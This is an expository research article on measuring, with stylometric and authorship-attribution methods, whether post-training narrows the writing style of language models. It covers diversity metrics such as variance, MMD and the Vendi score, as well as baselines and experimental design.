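# Measuring how post-training narrows the writing style of language models with authorship attribution methods

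## Writing style, authorship methods and post-training

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. Researchers work out who wrote a text by measuring features that readers seldom notice, such as how often "of" or "by" appears. They studied human writers for most of the field's history, and now apply the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

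A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict an enormous quantity of existing text, which yields a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into one that answers questions helpfully and in a manner people like. Many readers complain that the resulting models all sound the same, and a growing number of studies trace this to post-training. Stylometry distinguishes writers by their habits, so it is a natural way to check whether the complaint is true and how large the effect is.

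### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of them, but twelve remained in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied those twelve in their 1964 book, *Inference and Disputed Authorship*, which became the founding study of modern stylometry. They had summarised the work in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963).

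Average sentence length could not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, whose sentences average 34.55 and 34.59 words. Striking vocabulary was little better because it depends on the subject. An essay on the armed forces will use the word "war" far more than an essay on voting, whoever the author is. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual" and tried to exclude them. They relied heavily on function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Gill and Swartz (2011) describe function words as having little meaning of their own and defining the relationships between content words. A writer needs "of" and "to" on any subject, and hardly anyone plans how often to use them.

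Mosteller and Wallace had a computer for the calculations but no electronic text, so they cut a printed copy into individual words and counted those, as *Analyzing the Federalist Papers* (2025) recounts.

Their best single word was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. To see how a count becomes evidence, suppose that a word's appearances follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. If Hamilton's rate per thousand words is $\lambda_H$ and Madison's is $\lambda_M$, then finding the word $x$ times in an essay of $L$ thousand words changes the logarithm of the odds in Hamilton's favour by

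$$x \ln\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_M} - L(\lambda_H - \lambda_M).$$

A 2,000-word essay without the word "upon" gives log odds of −5.7, or odds of nearly 300 to 1 for Madison. If "upon" appears twice, the odds are about even. The analyst repeats this for every word on the list and adds the results, treating the words as independent.

Mosteller and Wallace distrusted odds this steep because a writer's rate for a word varies from one piece to the next. They therefore also used the negative binomial distribution, which allows for this variation, and on one essay the switch changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. Under this more cautious model, they still attributed all twelve essays to Madison. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after they lowered the odds to correct for known sources of exaggeration. They warned against taking the larger odds at face value, because no formula accounts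 for mistakes in the calculation or the chance that one man heavily revised the other's draft.

They were surprised that eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") gave stronger evidence as a group than "upon" did. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to the reissued book, credits the book with two principles that most later work accepted: look for evidence in frequent words, and combine the evidence from many words that are individually weak. Burrows' Delta, a distance between texts built from their most frequent words, uses both. This is usually thought to work because frequent words reflect habits that writers have trouble controlling on purpose.

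### How far style comes apart from content

Function words depend less on topic than other words do, but they still vary with it. Mosteller and Wallace themselves warned that pronouns and auxiliary verbs are "dangerously contextual". For example, a first-person story uses "I" and "was" often, whoever tells it.

Authorship shows in content words as well as function words. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on each of eight novelists, among them Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and tested which model best predicted a held-out book. With the text intact, they matched every book to its author. With only the function words left, the models reliably captured the habits of five of the eight novelists. With only the content words left, they did so for six, and the overall difference between the two conditions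 was not statistically significant.

The main reason to use function words, then, is to control for subject matter. A novelist's choice of subject is partly personal, so it may help a scholar identify the author. With a chatbot, the user chooses the subject, so a method that responds to subject matter will measure the prompts.

*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether anyone can separate style from content completely is an open question, and cites work in which several features that were in theory independent of topic correlated with it. This is a reason to compare texts on the same topics wherever possible, whichever features one counts.

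### Attribution and verification

Authorship problems come in two forms, and the difference matters once the "authors" are models.

In authorship attribution, the analyst has a list of candidates, with known texts by each, and picks the most likely author of a new text. The Federalist dispute is the smallest possible case, with two candidates. If the analyst assumes that the true author is on the list (a "closed set"), the method always returns a name, even when none of the candidates wrote the text. An "open-set" method can also return "none of these".

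In authorship verification, there is no list of candidates. The analyst must decide whether someone who wrote a known set of texts also wrote another, or whether two texts share an author. This is harder than attribution in one respect, because the analyst needs a fixed threshold for "similar enough" rather than only needing the right candidate to score higher than the others on the same text. The threshold has to hold for texts of different lengths and subjects, so Miralles-González and colleagues devote much of their method to making scores comparable across texts.

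Attribution shows whether one language model's prose is distinguishable from another's. Verification more directly measures the variety within a single model. A verifier can classify whether two stories that a model wrote for different prompts have the same author. If it classifies pairs from the post-trained model as having the same author much more often than pairs from the base model, the model's range of styles has probably shrunk.

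### From base model to chatbot

A base model continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, responds to the same phrase with two sentences about Bush's terms in office. The base model's text resembles web pages that might contain the prompt. Many different people wrote those pages, which is the reason to expect a base model to have many voices.

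Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict those answers word by word. In one example from Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the prompt is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and the model learns to imitate the three-line poem given as the answer.

Next comes preference tuning, which uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In Lambert's example the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions "the atmosphere and stuff" and says it's basically just physics. The annotator, who may be a person or another AI, picks the explanation with the scattering in it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many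 such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response $y$ to a prompt a score $r(y)$. They fit the scores so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

which means that a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of winning the comparison. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model that SFT produced. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It works on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model.

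The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 works through the addition and states a result. The reward is 1 if the result is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the solution is clumsy or elegant.

Commercial developers rarely publish the versions of a model between these stages, so outsiders can seldom tell what each stage changed. The main exception is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the base model, the checkpoints (saved copies) after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the data for every stage. The stages use very different kinds of data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that one small Olmo 3 model was trained on about 2.3 million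 worked solutions written by two other AI models in SFT, about 200,000 preference pairs in DPO, and about 105,000 prompts in RLVR.

Ettinger and colleagues included some instruction data and reasoning traces late in base training to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of chatbot-like text, so it is not strictly "untouched", and a comparison that starts from it may understate the total change.

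### Do tuned models write in fewer voices?

Preference tuning seems the post-training stage most likely to narrow style. Lambert describes it as largely about style and illustrates this with two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The model after SFT wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The version after DPO gave similar information in a longer answer, mostly numbered and bulleted lists with bold headings.

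That change of style is not evidence of narrowing, since a person who switches from letters to memos may write just as many different kinds of memo. Detecting narrowing requires many texts from the base model, many from the tuned model (the same model after post-training), and a measure of how much the texts in each group differ from one another in style. Here, "stylistic collapse" means a fall in that variation. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) also applies the phrase to the overuse and underuse of particular features. Across 13 models, it reports that sentences open with "However" far more often than in the baseline, while semicolons fall to 3.2% of their baseline rate. These figures are averages, and a model that avoids semicolons in every text could still vary a good deal in everything else.

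In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report some direct evidence of a fall in spread. They had four Olmo checkpoints continue human short stories and found that stylistic variety across the stories shrank over post-training. They measured style with a style embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts in a similar style lie close together. It is not yet known how well this kind of result holds for other authorship tools, types of text and models.

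The general diversity scores that machine-learning researchers already have can give opposite results, so they are not a simple substitute for authorship methods. Karouzos and colleagues used several of these scores on 16 responses to each prompt. For creative writing, a score based on the number of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final reasoning model, which suggests that the stories became much more varied. Between the same two models, a score based on how far apart the responses lie in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

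Both scores mix what a text is about with how it is written, in uncontrolled proportions, so they can rise or fall while style stays the same. If a model writes one story about a lighthouse and another about a bank robbery, both in the same brisk narration with short final sentences, both scores will be high because the stories share little vocabulary and even less meaning. If a lawyer and a teenager describe the same car crash, the meaning score will be low even though their voices are easy to tell apart.

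"Model collapse" is also distinct from stylistic collapse. It happens when developers train models on text that other models generated, then train further models on the output of those, and so on. Karouzos and colleagues, citing Shumailov and others, describe the result as a progressive disappearance of the tails of the distribution, with rare kinds of text dropping out first. Stylistic collapse can happen to a single model in a single round of post-training, even one that uses only human writing. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, though the two can overlap because SFT data often come from other models, as they did for Olmo 3.

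Narrowing matters most immediately to people who write with these models. Li and colleagues cite a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike as a group. An individual author would not notice the problem. People who evaluate models can also miss it, because they usually judge one or two responses at a time. In the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though variety in meaning fell by more than half. A reliable measure of style would also help researchers who study preference training see what raters and reward models favour, which may be much narrower than helpfulness.

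## Deciding what to measure and what to compare it with

The claim that post-training narrows style can mean several things. Studies often measure one of the following four quantities and draw conclusions about another.

- Spread across prompts is how much a model's style changes when the prompt changes. A model has plenty of it if its ghost stories and its letters to the council sound like different people.
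- Spread among repeated answers is how much the style varies when the model answers one prompt many times.
- Shift from human writing is how far the style of the model's texts lies from that of comparable human texts.
- Between-model distance is how far apart the typical styles of different models lie.

Only the two kinds of spread bear directly on stylistic collapse, and the other two quantities can change without it.

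The table below uses invented numbers and represents style only by average sentence length in words. A base model and its tuned version each answer three prompts twice. People answering the same prompts average 16 words per sentence. A second model averages 26 before post-training and 21 after.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, two answers | 8 and 16 | 13 and 15 |
| Prompt 2, two answers | 12 and 20 | 19 and 21 |
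| Prompt 3, two answers | 16 and 24 | 25 and 27 |
| Spread across prompts (highest prompt average minus lowest) | 8 | 12 |
| Spread among repeated answers (gap between the two) | 8 | 2 |
| Shift from human writing | 0 | 4 |
| Between-model distance | 10 | 1 |

Looking only at repeated answers would suggest a collapse here, while looking only at different prompts would suggest the opposite. Real data can also give conflicting results. In the Olmo story study, Li and colleagues found that spread fell for both *New Yorker* stories and workshop stories, but distance from human writing rose for the *New Yorker* stories and fell for the workshop stories.

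### Total variance

Real analyses describe each text by a style vector, which is a list of numbers such as the frequencies of 100 function words, or a style embedding. For $n$ texts with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average $\bar{x}$, the total variance is

$$V = \operatorname{tr}(\operatorname{Cov}(x)) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2.$$

The trace in this formula is the sum of the variances of the separate numbers in the vector. Dividing the model's $V$ by the $V$ of matched human texts gives a variance ratio. A ratio below 1 means the model's texts vary less than the human ones.

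Features with large values would dominate the sum, so the analyst usually standardises all the features first. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) did this with 67 linguistic features and seven tuned models. The models generally varied less than people in academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news, but more than people in spoken conversation. Averaging the ratio over all five kinds of text would have hidden this difference between conversation and the rest.

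The meaning of $V$ depends on which texts go into it. With one answer to each of many prompts, it mixes the spread between prompts with the spread among answers to the same prompt, and no later calculation on the variance alone can separate them. With repeated answers to each prompt, the law of total variance can separate them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this law to split the total variance of test scores into the variance of the true question averages and the average variance within a question. The same split holds for every number in a style vector, and so for the sum of their variances.

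There is one catch. An average of $K$ answers still contains some luck, so the observed prompt averages vary too much, and the analyst has to subtract the excess:

$$V_{\text{across}} = V_{\text{averages}} - \frac{V_{\text{repeated}}}{K}.$$

In the invented table, the base model's prompt averages (12, 16 and 20) have a variance of 16. Its answers to any one prompt have a variance of 32, so averages of two answers would have a variance of 16 by chance alone. Subtracting this leaves an estimated variance across prompts of zero, so the spread of 8 words in the base model's averages is no evidence that it adapts its sentences to the prompt. For the tuned model, the same calculation gives 36 − 1 = 35.

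### Maximum mean discrepancy

Variance stays the same if every text moves by the same amount in the same direction, so it cannot measure shift. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. It starts from a similarity function, or kernel, usually

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

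which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance $d$ between them grows. For human texts $h$ and model texts $m$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean} k(h,h') + \operatorname{mean} k(m,m') - 2\operatorname{mean} k(h,m).$$

Suppose two human texts have an average similarity of 0.5, two model texts 0.9, and a human and a model text 0.4. Then MMD² is 0.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6. If people and the model wrote alike, all three averages would be equal and the result would be zero. With a Gaussian kernel like this one, the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An unbiased estimate from a finite sample can be slightly negative.

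MMD estimates shift when the second set of texts is human, and between-model distance when it comes from another model. It also depends on how much the texts in each set vary, so a model whose texts all sat exactly at the human average would still get a positive MMD. Interpreting a high MMD therefore requires a variance ratio, and preferably the distance between the two averages as well.

MMD values computed with different widths $\sigma$ are not comparable, so Nieth and colleagues fixed one width for each kind of text. Li and colleagues chose the width separately for each comparison, so the direction of their changes in MMD is more trustworthy than the size.

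### The Vendi score

Neither variance nor MMD counts styles. A model with two very different voices can have the same variance as a model with twenty moderately different ones. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a solution from ecology, where researchers summarise a population by its effective number of species. The analyst fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of texts, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

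$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and are treated like each species' share of a population. If 100 texts fall into two equal groups, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the score is 2. If the groups contain 90 and 10 texts, the score is 1.38, because the second style is rare. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula with an adjustable "order". Low orders give rare items more weight, which is useful for researchers who suspect that post-training removes unusual styles first.

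The more common alternative is the average distance between pairs of texts, which levels off quickly as the number of styles grows. With equal-sized and wholly dissimilar groups, it is 0.5 for two styles, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty, while the Vendi score is 2, 10 and 20. Total variance has the same weakness because it always equals half the average squared distance between pairs, which for embeddings scaled to length 1 is the average cosine distance. The variance ratio is convenient because it can be split into parts, but it is a poor measure of how many styles a model has.

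Like variance, the Vendi score estimates whatever kind of spread the texts contain. Karouzos and colleagues collected sets of 16 repeated answers, in which the score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final tuned models. However, they computed similarity from meaning, not style. The score can't exceed the number of texts, so the sets being compared must be the same size.

*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) splits the Vendi score for answers to many different prompts into two factors, one for variety that comes from the prompts and one for variety that the model adds. In an example from an image generator, the ordinary score was higher for images of one dog and one bird in many scenes that the prompts had specified. The conditional score was higher for images of many breeds of dog and bird generated from similar prompts.

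An "effective number of styles" comes out far below the number of styles a careful reader would distinguish, because similarities between real texts are rarely 0. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, computed the score with a style embedding for about 800 human essays and about 800 by language models on the same topics. The human essays scored 3.3 and the models' essays 1.57, but a score of 3.3 does not mean that the people wrote in only about three styles.

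### One model against many writers

The essay comparison also illustrates the main error in this field, which is to compare one model with many writers and then conclude that the model's style is uniform.

Suppose a corpus contains one essay by each of 500 people. Differences between people contribute 6 units of variance, and each person's variation from day to day contributes 4, so the corpus has a variance of 10. If one of these people wrote all 500 essays, the variance would be about 4, and its ratio to the corpus's variance would be 0.4. A model with a ratio of 0.5 would look monotonous beside the corpus but would vary more than a typical person in it.

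Comparing a model with a crowd is still useful for measuring how much variety is lost when one writer replaces many. If thousands of people let one chatbot write for them, their writing would become less varied as a whole, even if the chatbot is as versatile as one of them. But any single ghostwriter would cause a similar loss, so the comparison cannot show that post-training had any effect.

A fairer comparison is with a single author, which shows whether the model varies less than one person does. The analyst collects many texts by one person, on prompts like the model's, and computes the same measure. Because some writers are much more versatile than others, the analyst should repeat this for many people and report where the model falls in their range. Such data are hard to find, because few people have answered a hundred set prompts, and a columnist's or novelist's collected works cover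 a narrow range of subjects.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses an easier substitute. It divides the gap between model and human passages by the typical difference between two consecutive passages of human text. This is a demanding standard because neighbouring passages usually share a writer, a subject and a mood, and one person's writing would vary more over a year.

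A many-author baseline is the right comparison for finding out how large a distance arises by chance. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts from the same corpus and computed the MMD between them. With 600 texts in each set, MMD² between the human sets stayed below about 0.0025, and every model lay further away than that, so the shift is not a sampling accident. But 600 texts by one person would probably also exceed that limit, since individuals have habits of their own. To see whether a model is further out than individual authors are, one would compute each author's distance from all the others and compare the model's distance with those.

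Comparing human writers with several pooled models is also fairer than comparing them with one, although a handful of models is still a small group of authors. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) scored sets of news texts on how varied their grammatical constructions were and how evenly they were used. Human journalism scored 3.342, single models scored between 3.221 and 3.284, and all the models together scored 3.265. Pooling did not close the gap because the models favoured the same common constructions. The result depends on the feature measured, since every model except one scored above the human texts on word types.

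The most direct control is the base model itself. Using it isolates what changed in this particular model and avoids comparing one model with many human writers. Li and colleagues identified this one-against-many problem and avoided it by comparing five continuations of the same story opening from each checkpoint. Spread among the final model's continuations was 0.43 times the base model's. However, some of a base model's variety is undesirable, such as rambling and abrupt changes of register, and on *New Yorker* stories its variance was about six times the human level. A drop from that level can be an improvement, so the base model shows how much post-training narrowed the style, but human baselines are needed to judge whether the narrowing went too far.

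### Calibrating a measure with known authors

All these scores have arbitrary units. Human texts with known authors can give them a meaning, and can reveal whether the measure works at all. The procedure is simple:

1. Find a corpus in which each author wrote many texts, ideally on shared topics.
2. Build three samples of 100 texts each, all of similar length. One has a single author, one has five authors with 20 texts each, and one has twenty authors with five texts each.
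3. Compute the measure on all three samples, and repeat a few hundred times with different authors.
4. Check that the score nearly always rises from one author to five and from five to twenty.
5. Compute the same score on 100 texts from the base model and 100 from the tuned model, and see where they fall on the human scale.

If the base model's text scored like the work of twenty people and the tuned model's text like the work of one, "fewer voices" would have a concrete meaning. A measure that fails step 4 should not be used on models.

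The main risk is mistaking differences in subject matter for differences in style. If each author writes about a different hobby, a measure of topic will rank the samples perfectly by number of authors. This can be tested by adding topics to one author's sample. If the score rises as much as it does when authors are added, the measure is detecting topic rather than style.

The closest published test seems to be on recorded speech. Su and colleagues divided the same 327 sentences among two, three, four or five speakers, so that only the voices changed. The Vendi score was 12.6 with two speakers, 20.7 with three, 24.8 with four and 26.5 with five. The scores ranked the sets correctly but did not match the number of speakers. Each added speaker also raised the score by less, from 8.1 for the third to 1.7 for the fifth. A style measure that behaved like this could distinguish one author from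 five but might not reliably distinguish twenty from fifty.

The number of authors isn't the only thing that affects a score. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, separate three properties of a collection: the number of categories, how evenly the items fill them, and how different the categories are. They tested 21 measures on datasets with a known order on each property, and no measure responded to only one of the three. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation with the true order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, which was graph-based. Average pairwise distance did so much worse that they advise against using it. Their categories were topics and their texts were single sentences, so the ranking of measures may not carry over to the style of whole stories. Their results do suggest a second calibration that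 compares five very different authors with twenty similar ones, because a measure could easily score the five higher.

### Resampling prompts

If a model answers 50 prompts 20 times each, the 1,000 texts are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about how much its style varies across prompts. For example, if one prompt asks for a sea shanty, all 20 answers to it will be unusual in the same way.

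An error estimate that treats the texts as independent will usually be too small. Miller analyzed two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and allowing for the grouping by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on the other. In the extreme case, where all the answers in a group agree, each group counts as one observation.

The remedy is to resample whole prompts. The analyst draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, keeps all 20 answers to each, and recomputes the measure. After doing this a thousand times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. For story continuations, the analyst resamples whole stories. Li and colleagues did this for their variance ratios but resampled sentences for their MMD values, and they caution that the MMD intervals do not reflect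 uncertainty about the stories.

For human writing, the unit of analysis should often be the author. One of their corpora has 230 workshop stories by only 28 writers, so a few unusual writers could shift its baseline considerably.

Base and tuned models should answer the same prompts, and each round should use the same draw of prompts for both. The effect of prompts that encourage varied writing in both models then largely cancels out. A correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of the difference in their averages compared with unpaired scores, according to Miller's formula for paired comparisons.

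Sampling with replacement can produce duplicate texts, which lower the Vendi score. Sampling smaller sets without replacement avoids this, as long as the analyst accounts for the smaller size when calculating the confidence interval.

### Default voice and reachable range

Everything so far concerns a model's default voice, the style it writes in when the prompt leaves style open. The range of styles it can produce on request is a separate matter, and post-training could plausibly widen that range while making the default voice more uniform. For example, a tuned model may narrate every story in the same tidy style, yet write very well as a bitter retired sailor when asked. Its base model may write in many voices but be unable to follow that request.

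The prompts determine which of the two a study measures. If half the prompts name a style and half do not, a large spread across prompts may reflect the instructions rather than the model's own variety. The analyst should therefore run the two kinds of prompt as separate experiments and compute the four quantities for each.

Models seem to differ in the range of styles they can reach. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate human reviewers and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. Reviews by four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2, lay further from the human reviews and appeared less varied than those by the other two. Such maps distort distances, so this one is only weak evidence of how much less varied the four models' reviews were.

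Nieth and colleagues put up to three human texts into the prompt. This brought some models closer to human writing, usually by a small amount, but none of them came as close as human samples are to each other by chance. That experiment tested shift rather than range. To test range, one would ask the model to imitate twenty different authors, giving it a sample of each, and use the calibrated measure to estimate how many distinct authors the imitations are equivalent to.

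## Generating comparable text from base and tuned models

To measure stylistic collapse, a researcher needs two sets of texts that differ only in the model that wrote them. This is hard to get because a base model continues text, while a tuned model answers requests. Given the prompt "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper", a tuned model writes a story. A base model may also write one, but it may instead add a word limit and a due date, as if the prompt came from a homework sheet, or list nine more story ideas. The base model's texts will look much more varied, partly because they include different kinds of documents.

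### Prompt designs

One solution is to have both models continue a human passage. Li and colleagues did this with short stories, and Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, did it with the first 500 words of texts from many genres. This suits base models and keeps topic and genre close to those of a human text. However, the passage also supplies a style, so the design mostly tests how well a model maintains someone else's style and reveals less about its default style. Milička and colleagues gave base models only the passage but had to add an instruction for tuned models, which otherwise tended to summarise or analyse it. That instruction asked for a continuation "in the same manner and style", so only the tuned models were explicitly told to match the style.

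Another option is a few-shot prompt, which contains several example requests with their answers, followed by a new request. Both models can then receive the same text. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) used few-shot prompts to compare base and tuned versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, at writing comments on Reddit news posts. However, models copy the style of the examples. If all the examples are chatty, the answers will probably be chatty too, and a base model may follow them more closely than a tuned one because it has only learned to continue text. This would reduce the range of styles in the base model's answers and make the narrowing from post-training look smaller than it is. Drawing new examples from many different writers for each prompt reduces this problem, as long as both models get the same examples.

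The third design gives each model its usual format, which is plain text for the base model and a chat template for the tuned one. A chat template wraps the request in fixed text, including special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. This design is closest to how people use the models, but it changes the model and the prompt at the same time.

### The effect of the chat template

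Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested the effect of the template alone. They gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks that included completing stories and answering questions. For most tasks they collected ten answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The bare instruction produced more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story task, removing the template doubled the average distance between answers from Llama 3 8B, from 0.19 to 0.38. When they asked a model 1,024 times for a random piece of news, the template produced stories overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction also produced many about sport, health and politics.

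Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", still left the answers less varied than the bare instruction did. The conversational layout, as well as the markers, therefore seems to reduce variety.

Most of these results concern meaning and topic. The results closest to style are from the news task, where texts generated with the bare instruction varied more in length, number of sentences and proportion of content words. The proportion of content words is a crude stylometric feature, since a text with a smaller share of content words has a larger share of function words.

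Some of the extra variety may instead come from worse or stranger answers, because a tuned model without its template is working in a format it rarely saw in post-training. Templated answers did win more often in a separate quality test. Yun and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on instructions without any template, which removes the format mismatch, and they conclude that it was about as varied as an ordinary tuned model given bare instructions. This holds for one story task (0.53 against 0.55), and the new model was more varied at answering questions. But on the other two story tasks it scored 0.40 and 0.39, which is closer to the ordinary model with its template (0.36 and 0.38) than without it (0.47 and 0.46). For those stories, the mismatch may account for most of the effect.

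Whether the template's effect counts as stylistic collapse depends on the question. One reason to count it is that people who use a chatbot always get the template. Another is that post-training must have created most of the model's reaction to the markers, since a base model has not learned to treat them as the start of a chatbot's reply. But a study of how far the model has narrowed in general should separate the template's effect from the rest of the narrowing by comparing three conditions: the base model with a bare prompt, the tuned model with the same bare prompt, and the tuned model with its template. If the spreads are 10, 7 and 4, half of the drop appears only when the template is present.

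### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a program then draws one. The temperature $t$ changes these probabilities before the draw. In the definition given by *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), a token with probability $Q(x)$ gets the new probability

$$Q_t(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}.$$

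A temperature of 1 doesn't change the probabilities, higher values make them more even, and values near 0 make the program choose the most likely token almost every time. Top-p removes unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the program keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to reach a total probability of 95%.

These settings can greatly change the amount of variety without any training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) estimated the effective number of distinguishable continuations of short phrases. For an OLMo model, the estimate was 297 when they sampled from its own probabilities and 219 when they always took the most likely token. The real continuations in its training data scored 339, so even a model sampled at its own probabilities may vary less than the text it learned from. However, the continuations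 were only two to four tokens long, which is too short to have a style.

Both models should have the same sampling settings, but these can affect them differently. Suppose a tuned model gives three possible next words probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, while its base model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. These settings raise the tuned model's most likely word to 98%, which exceeds the 95% limit by itself, so the program always chooses it. The base model's probabilities become 61%, 26% and 13%, and all three words remain possible. A low temperature therefore exaggerates an existing difference between the models.

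Karouzos and colleagues checked their sampling settings against those recommended for the base model, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. Their own settings lowered the base model's variety in meaning by 11% on average, which is small compared with the 62% drop they found after SFT on reasoning data. But they checked only the base model, so the low temperature could still have narrowed the tuned models more. It would be safer to sample both models at a temperature of 1 without top-p, then repeat the comparison at the settings people normally use.

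### Whether a higher temperature restores variety

Raising the temperature makes a tuned model's answers more varied, but the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't restore the variety lost in tuning. Yun and colleagues found that variety rose much less with the chat template than without it. In the Reddit experiment, the tuned Qwen models produced a much narrower range of meanings than the base models, and at high enough temperatures the comments became incoherent. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) explains that a higher temperature only samples more broadly from the same distribution. Its own method for recovering variety instead changes the model by restoring selected layers.

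None of these experiments measured style with authorship features, and temperature may work even less well on those. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% into about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the most likely word at each position stays the most likely. A voice depends on consistent choices over a whole text. If a model rarely uses semicolons, a higher temperature will probably scatter a few more through all its stories, whereas variety in style would mean many semicolons in some stories and none in others. But an unusual first sentence can set the tone for everything after it, and a higher temperature makes unusual first sentences more common. A direct test would raise the tuned model's temperature until its texts start to break down, and check at each step whether they score like the work of a larger number of human authors.

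### Cleaning the texts

The researcher should check topic and genre both before and after generation. If the prompt asks for "a news story", one model may write mostly about science and the other about many subjects, and a difference in subject will look like a difference in style. Naming the subject in the prompt helps, but a base model can still produce an advertisement or a comment thread. The researcher should therefore reject texts of the wrong genre from both models, report how many there were, and replace them with new samples so that every prompt has the same number of texts from each model.

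A tuned model usually stops when its answer is complete. A base model may keep going until it reaches the length limit or, given a few-shot prompt, finish the answer and then write another request. The stopping rule should therefore cut each text where a new request begins, then trim all texts from both models to the same number of words.

Formatting is harder to deal with, because deleting the Markdown symbols for bold text, headings and bullets still leaves each list as a string of fragments with few function words. It is better to ask for continuous prose or to leave out answers that are mostly lists. Openings such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation" and the reasoning traces that some models write before answering also need to be removed. All of these are real features of tuned models' output, so removing them narrows the question to how the model writes prose.

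Repetition loops can distort the results in either direction. If a text gets stuck on "the rain fell on the roof", a third of its words are "the", and a few texts like this can greatly increase the spread of a base model's function-word rates. The same loops lower a score based on distinct words and phrases. They may partly explain why this score was so much higher for the tuned model's stories than for the base model's in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, since the base model's stories differed widely in meaning yet used few distinct phrases. Milička and colleagues saw occasional loops at a temperature of 0, while at a temperature of 1 the texts tended to drift from the original topic or style. A simple screen measures how much of each text consists of repeated ten-word sequences and rejects any text with more repetition than human writing in the same genre.

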